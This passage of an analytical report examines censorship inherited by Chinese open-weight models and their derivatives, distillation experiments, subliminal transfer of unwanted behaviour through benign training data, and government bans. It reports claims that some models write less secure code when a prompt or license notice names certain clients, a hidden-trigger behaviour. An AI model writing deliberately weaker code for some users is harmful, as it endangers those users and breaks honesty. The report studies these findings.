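| Politically sensitive content about China | Not disclosed | None, according to CTGT |

DeepSeek's examples covered general-purpose requests, so they could have included R1's stock answers about Taiwan or its apologies, which a model trained on them would learn to repeat. It wouldn't take many, since ten of R1's stock answers were enough to make the Qwen model in *R1dacted* censor most of its answers about Taiwan. CTGT's finance problems contained no such text for its model to copy.

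Several commenters objected that this made CTGT's result obvious. Others replied that CTGT needed data without political content because it was testing for subliminal learning, in which a model picks up its teacher's traits from unrelated data. In the best-known experiment, a model picked up its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers.

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that unwanted behavior can pass from one model to another through benign training data. The researchers altered the activations of a Llama 2 model and a Qwen2.5 model to change their behavior, then trained other models using only benign data from each. The unwanted behavior carried over when they tested the new models on 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. A company therefore can't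 assume that training data are safe just because they contain nothing objectionable.

Subliminal learning seems to depend on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, or at least the same model family. Gorlla gives this as a reason to expect no transfer from DeepSeek to GPT-OSS. But it can't explain why DeepSeek's distilled models turned out differently, because they didn't share R1's starting weights either. This makes it more likely that R1-70B learned its refusals from the content of its training examples.

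A model can evidently learn to identify as another model without taking on its politics. *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that a Qwen model trained to identify itself as Anthropic's Claude didn't adopt Claude's positions on sensitive questions about China.

The difference in the amount of training leaves some doubt about whether the content caused the censorship. CTGT's write-up lists 176 examples for one form of training and 181 for another, so its model had far less opportunity to change than DeepSeek's. Researchers could train one copy of GPT-OSS on 800,000 of DeepSeek's answers with everything about China removed, and a second copy with a small share of political answers left in. If only the second copy censored, the political answers would be responsible.

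CTGT next plans to distill a Chinese teacher into a Chinese model such as Qwen. That will be useful to companies that already build on Qwen, but Qwen has its own censorship, and a teacher from another model family wouldn't share Qwen's starting weights. A stricter test of subliminal learning would use a student built from the same base model as V4 Flash.

Some claims of bias in DeepSeek's distilled models are irrelevant to this question. Hirundo's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B Debiased*, from early 2025, reports reducing bias in the smallest Llama-based model by up to 76 percent, but this work concerned fairness, for example toward customers, and Llama may have had the same bias before DeepSeek trained it. Enkrypt found that about 31 percent of a small distilled model's answers were biased, a figure that also needs to be compared with the original model's.

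### Downloads, hosting and upkeep

Hugging Face counted 57,030 downloads of R1 1776 in the month before November 17, 2025, nine months after its release, and listed 11 models that other developers had fine-tuned from it. R1 itself had 285 fine-tuned versions on the site, including R1 1776.

Qwen models have been downloaded far more often than R1 1776. The family had passed 3 billion downloads by August 2026, according to CBS News. That total is cumulative and covers many models, while the R1 1776 figure covers one model in one month. But even if R1 1776 had kept its November rate for a full year, it would have had fewer than 700,000 downloads. Download counts also include repeated and automated downloads, so neither figure measures how many people use a model.

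Smaller derivatives may hardly spread. In February 2025, Hirundo's modified Llama-based model had 11 downloads in the preceding month, though it was new. CTGT built the model it distilled from DeepSeek only for research and doesn't sell it, but visitors can try it in an online playground.

Users who don't have the hardware to run a derivative also need a service that hosts it. Perplexity offered R1 1776 through its own API. OpenRouter's listing, *R1 1776* (2025), was still online in June 2026, although that doesn't show how much anyone used the model. By then, Chinese open-weight models accounted for more than 45 percent of usage on OpenRouter, up from less than 2 percent in late 2024. None of the hosting services connected to Hugging Face offered Hirundo's modified Llama model in February 2025.

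Large companies have mostly built on the original models. Uber said in April 2026 that its food-delivery search ran on a Qwen "backbone", and Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company's customer service chatbot relied heavily on Qwen. Both may have retrained Qwen for their own purposes, and neither responded to CBS News.

Keeping a modified model up to date is harder than publishing it. Lin called his modified Qwen 2 a "one-off" and wrote that he wouldn't support the code. Perplexity based R1 1776 on the January 2025 version of R1, and DeepSeek has since published R1-0528, V3.1 and V4. Anyone who wants the abilities of DeepSeek's newer models has to use an official release or wait for somebody to modify one.

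An adapter that reduces censorship in one model may not work on a newer one. According to *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, an adapter trained for Qwen3.6 raised Qwen3.8-27B's score only from 10 to 12 out of 18, and a new adapter trained on Qwen3.8 did no better. The model still failed every attempt at several questions about Tiananmen. A Qwen3.6 model trained on the same data had scored a perfect 18, but that score probably exaggerates the contrast, because in nbeerbower's tests one merged version of Qwen3.6 already scored 18 without the adapter, while the standard version reached only 13.6 with it.

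Nous Research had more success with the same Qwen3.8-27B and concluded that its political training was "shallow". Nous used 52.8 million tokens, far more data than the 492 pairs of answers used to train nbeerbower's Qwen3.6 adapter. It describes the cost as insignificant next to that of pretraining, which is true for an AI lab but a less helpful comparison for a hobbyist. Whoever pays for the training also has to repeat it, along with the tests for accuracy and lost safeguards, each time Alibaba releases a new model.

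## How developers, users and governments responded

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba appears to have replied publicly to the testers or announced changes to its official releases that would save outsiders from having to retrain each new model. Most of the visible response has come from other companies and from governments, often for reasons largely unrelated to censorship or code.

### Unanswered questions

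In September 2025, DeepSeek did not answer the *Washington Post*'s questions about CrowdStrike's findings. It also did not respond to Semafor for a July 2026 article on CTGT's distillation experiment. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond when a reporter contacted them about Booz Allen's study for Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*. Alibaba also did not reply to CBS News about Hirundo's findings on Qwen.

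There is less evidence of how the Qwen team reacted to the latest tests. The community site behind *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* searched for a response and had found none by November 1, 2026, but it doesn't mention asking the team. Hirundo had published its code results only 11 days earlier, and Interpretic had released its edited model the day before.

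In its documentation, DeepSeek acknowledges that its models can skip their reasoning, which is one symptom of the censorship, and recommends a prompt format that prevents this. The advice doesn't mention politics, so users who follow it may get fewer stock answers without learning why.

Only tests of newer releases can show whether the models have changed. CTGT's results for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Interpretic's for Qwen3.8-27B show that the censorship has persisted. Scores for DeepSeek's models rose and fell between releases, but that doesn't mean DeepSeek was reacting to a tester.

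If R1 did write worse code for Tibetans, published results don't show whether DeepSeek has since fixed the problem, because Booz Allen left out V4-Pro's results for the Tibetan client.

Security researchers often warn a software maker privately before they publish a flaw, so it can prepare a fix. CrowdStrike doesn't mention warning DeepSeek in its account of the R1 tests. The *Post*'s questions gave DeepSeek about two months' notice before CrowdStrike published its full account, but DeepSeek couldn't have repeated the test without CrowdStrike's unpublished tasks. Neither Fox News nor CBS News mentions any advance notice from Booz Allen or Hirundo.

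Chinese officials have replied more readily than the companies, but mostly to accusations about matters other than censorship. When several countries restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China would never encourage companies to collect data illegally, according to CGTN (2025), the international arm of China's state broadcaster. The next month, his colleague Mao Ning objected to the US Commerce Department's ban on DeepSeek on government devices and accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, according to CGTN's *China opposes U.S. government's ban on DeepSeek* (2025).

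The closest thing to an official comment on political content came on February 10, 2025, when Guo answered a question about the worldwide attention to DeepSeek. He said that China advocated open-source AI and wanted to make the technology more accessible. Global Times headlined its report *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM* (2025). That objection neither confirms nor denies that the models censor anything.

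### From a bug report to an official fix

The path of a fix in open-source software is a useful comparison because each of its steps has a rough counterpart for a model.

| Step | A bug in open-source software | Political censorship in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A user posts steps that reproduce the bug | Testers publish their findings, sometimes with the prompts |
| Patch | Someone rewrites a few lines of code | Someone trains an adapter or publishes altered weights |
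| Review | Maintainers read the new lines and run tests | Nobody can read the change, so reviewers must test the model's behavior again |
| Merge | Maintainers add the lines to the official code | Alibaba would have to adopt the weights or train the new behavior into its own model |
| Release | The next update carries the fix to everyone | Without Alibaba, users get the fix only by switching to the modified model |

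Software security has public catalogs that give each known flaw a number. The closest equivalent for the code findings may be an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The AI-generated summary in that entry, *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), lists Kimi K2.5 among the models that write significantly more vulnerable code for the US government. But Booz Allen, which tested the models, had found no change in Kimi's score, so a developer who relied on the entry would be looking for a fault that the testers never reported.

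A report also has to identify exactly what the tester ran. If a hosting company's settings contributed to the result, Alibaba could retrain Qwen without fixing the problem. A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team had accessed the Chinese models online, not locally, but Help Net Security reports that the team did both.

Modified models are much like software forks, the separate versions that programmers can publish when a program's maintainers reject their patches, but they are harder to keep current. A programmer can often reapply a patch to the next release, while an adapter trained for Qwen3.6 had little effect on Qwen3.8. Anyone who wanted Alibaba to adopt a fix might do better to offer the training examples and tests, which Alibaba could use on its next model.

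Adopting a fix for censorship could also put Alibaba in breach of the Interim Measures, unless it kept a separate version for its public Chinese service. Fixing the code gap would not breach the Measures, because they don't require a model to write insecure code for anyone, and Article 4 calls for more reliable output.

### Legal duty, commercial interest and indifference

Legal duty is a good explanation for why Chinese developers leave the censorship in place. They have also shown that they will change their models when Beijing has concerns. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the preceding weeks, China's Commerce Ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The companies can evidently suppress a behavior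 when they want to. But avoiding an export ban is also good for business, so it is unclear whether they acted because of legal pressure or commercial interest.

Chinese content law is a weaker explanation for why the companies don't answer questions. In September 2026, three US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as common practice. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond, although the rules on political content don't stop companies from defending themselves against that charge. Their silence about Tiananmen or insecure code may therefore be part of a general reluctance to talk to foreign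 reporters.

Silence may also be the safest option. Admitting to political training would confirm foreign customers' fears, and anyone with a copy of the weights could challenge a denial. The criticism also hasn't stopped people from adopting Chinese models. Webster says the benefits of open release for the companies include attention from investors and skilled workers, and perhaps more customers for Chinese cloud services. The companies have little reason to risk these benefits by publicly arguing about censorship.

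Outsiders can't tell from a company's silence whether it decided a reply wasn't worth the trouble or never considered the matter. They would need internal documents or a candid employee to find out.

Developers' responses to the code claims could better separate law from the other explanations. If a developer fixed a well-documented code gap but kept the political refusals, legal duty would be the most likely reason for the difference. If it fixed neither, the law couldn't be the whole explanation. Nobody can apply this test yet, because the evidence for the code gaps is weak enough that a developer could reasonably doubt them.

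A second test would be for a developer to publish a less censored model for foreign users. Webster points out that Beijing could stop companies from releasing weights but has let the releases continue. They continued after Perplexity published R1 1776, so Chinese officials seem to tolerate foreigners removing the censorship. It is unknown whether they would let DeepSeek remove it.

### Companies that changed or avoided the models

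Some companies responded by modifying the models. Nous Research retrained Qwen and cited the code studies as one reason. In a statement quoted by Cybernews, it said several studies had found that Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when they believed they were working for an American entity. That overstates the findings, since the large effects for American clients came from one model, Qwen3-Coder.

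CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, told Semafor that financial firms and other regulated companies hesitate to use anything based on Chinese models, partly because they fear that inherited censorship could skew the results. A bank, for instance, might wonder how such a model would describe risk in China's property market. Gorlla says that requests for approval go up the hierarchy and stall. He has a commercial interest, since CTGT sells customized models to such firms, but the company doesn't use Chinese models in the products it ships either.

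Firms that use Chinese open-weight models can face criticism. In March 2026, critics objected when Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 as the base for its Composer 2 model.

CrowdStrike advises companies that want to keep using a model to test it thoroughly in the environment where they will use it, because generic benchmarks may miss the problem. Uren concluded that DeepSeek users should be fine if they don't mention Tibet or other sensitive topics. But users don't always control what a model reads. Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox News that a coding agent may receive an existing codebase with a license notice at the top naming the company or agency that owns it. If a client's name does affect the code a model writes, that notice could trigger the effect even if no one types the name into a prompt. Heim called Booz Allen's study credible but thought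 the security difference was probably small in practice.

### How politicians used the findings

Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had already sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, cited CrowdStrike's research as proof that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" to undermine US national security. Uren thought LaHood's comments were not entirely justified on technical grounds, but expected such distinctions to matter little in a geopolitical dispute.

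Fox News showed Booz Allen's report to Tom Cotton, a Republican senator. He replied that American companies shouldn't write code with Chinese models, and that the federal government shouldn't buy software from companies that do.

The claims have also grown stronger as they have moved into policy debates. The think tank FDD titled its brief on CrowdStrike's findings *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). A legislator who read only the title would see only the explanation that CrowdStrike considered unlikely. Heim likewise found it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted the triggers in Booz Allen's test.

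### Restrictions based on data security

Most government restrictions on DeepSeek came before the code findings, so they can't be a response to them. Texas, New York and Virginia acted by executive order or similar measures in early 2025, months before CrowdStrike's first results appeared. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) also describes bills in Georgia and Kansas that would keep DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state devices. The Commerce Department had imposed its own device ban by March.

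The reasons for Virginia's order are typical. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists possible Chinese government access to user data, unencrypted data transmission, and other security flaws.

A US Senate bill also targets the company's products. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it would cover the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek. It is unclear whether the bill would cover a copy of the weights running on an agency's own computers, which needn't send DeepSeek any data.

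Taiwan's National Security Bureau came closer to acting on the censorship findings. In November 2025, it warned citizens that five Chinese AI services, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, might take a pro-China stance, distort history or spread disinformation. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese DeepSeek-R1 AI Generates Insecure Code When Prompts Mention Tibet or Uyghurs* (2025), the bureau also warned that the models could write code for attacking other systems, a different security concern from CrowdStrike's. The statement was advice to the public and came before CrowdStrike's full account.

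The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has issued the broadest American measure so far, an order requiring civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they have. DHS published the order in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) and other reports date it to July 24, but Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, gives June 26.

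DHS's main concern is that DeepSeek's services collect personal information and send prompts to servers in China, where the government has wide powers to demand data. It also cites security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app and claims that the models "may contain malware". MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that DHS also warned about inaccurate, biased or harmful content in the models' output.

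Little evidence suggests that the code tests prompted the order. The sources Bot Mutiny names from the order's footnotes are DeepSeek's privacy policy, a congressional committee report and an analysis of the iPhone app. The order names no Chinese AI company except DeepSeek and its affiliates. If Booz Allen's results had been the reason, Alibaba would have been a more obvious target, because naming a federal agency had raised the score of its Qwen model far more than DeepSeek's.

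But the order covers more than services that send data to China. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) explains that agencies must also remove products that other companies developed using DeepSeek's technology. On a plain reading, that includes a product built on R1 1776, even if it runs entirely on American servers and answers questions about Tiananmen.

Agencies could request an exception within 60 days of the order, giving a compelling reason and any alternative ways to reduce the risk. If the period began on July 24, it ended on September 22, almost four weeks before the order became public. A vendor with a modified model might therefore have had no chance to help an agency argue for an exception.

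Cohere, the Canadian developer that reported Qwen's attempt to contact a server in Beijing, has asked governments to clarify whether their restrictions cover Chinese models running on government computers, according to The Indian Express. The answer matters because the data-security argument is strong for DeepSeek's app but much weaker for an isolated local copy, though such a copy can still censor answers and write insecure code.

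### Whether removable censorship is a reason against bans

Booz Allen supports its recommended ban by pointing to Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecom companies whose equipment the United States has spent billions of dollars removing. Blocking a model early would be cheaper than finding and replacing its code later, but this argument holds only if the code is worse.

Jane Horvath, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn and Apple's former chief privacy officer, told Semafor that CTGT's research "calls into question whether it makes sense to ban these models". She described the models as raw materials. If an American company can train out the censorship, or use a Chinese model's outputs without inheriting it, a ban on the original model also blocks uncensored products.

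Lukasz Olejnik, a senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that banning open models would harm both innovation and national security, and that American and European companies should release better ones. He also thought Booz Allen had published too little evidence to support claims about Chinese models as a class. Booz Allen Hamilton (2026) partly agrees on the need for alternatives, citing "a clear gap on the lower-end of the market" for models that compete on price as well as accuracy.

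The main reply to Horvath is that most people run the original models. Derivatives have far fewer downloads than the official Qwen models, and a company that builds on Qwen for customer service has no particular reason to test it on Tiananmen. The ability to remove the censorship protects only people who know about it and choose a modified copy. CTGT's result also covers only one pair of models and doesn't address code security.

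A government worried about censorship could take account of both arguments with a narrower rule. It could require suppliers to test the exact model they deploy, whatever its country of origin, and publish the results. It could then allow an American derivative that passed and bar an official release that failed. This rule would not cover data sent to DeepSeek's servers, but a separate restriction on its app and hosted services could.
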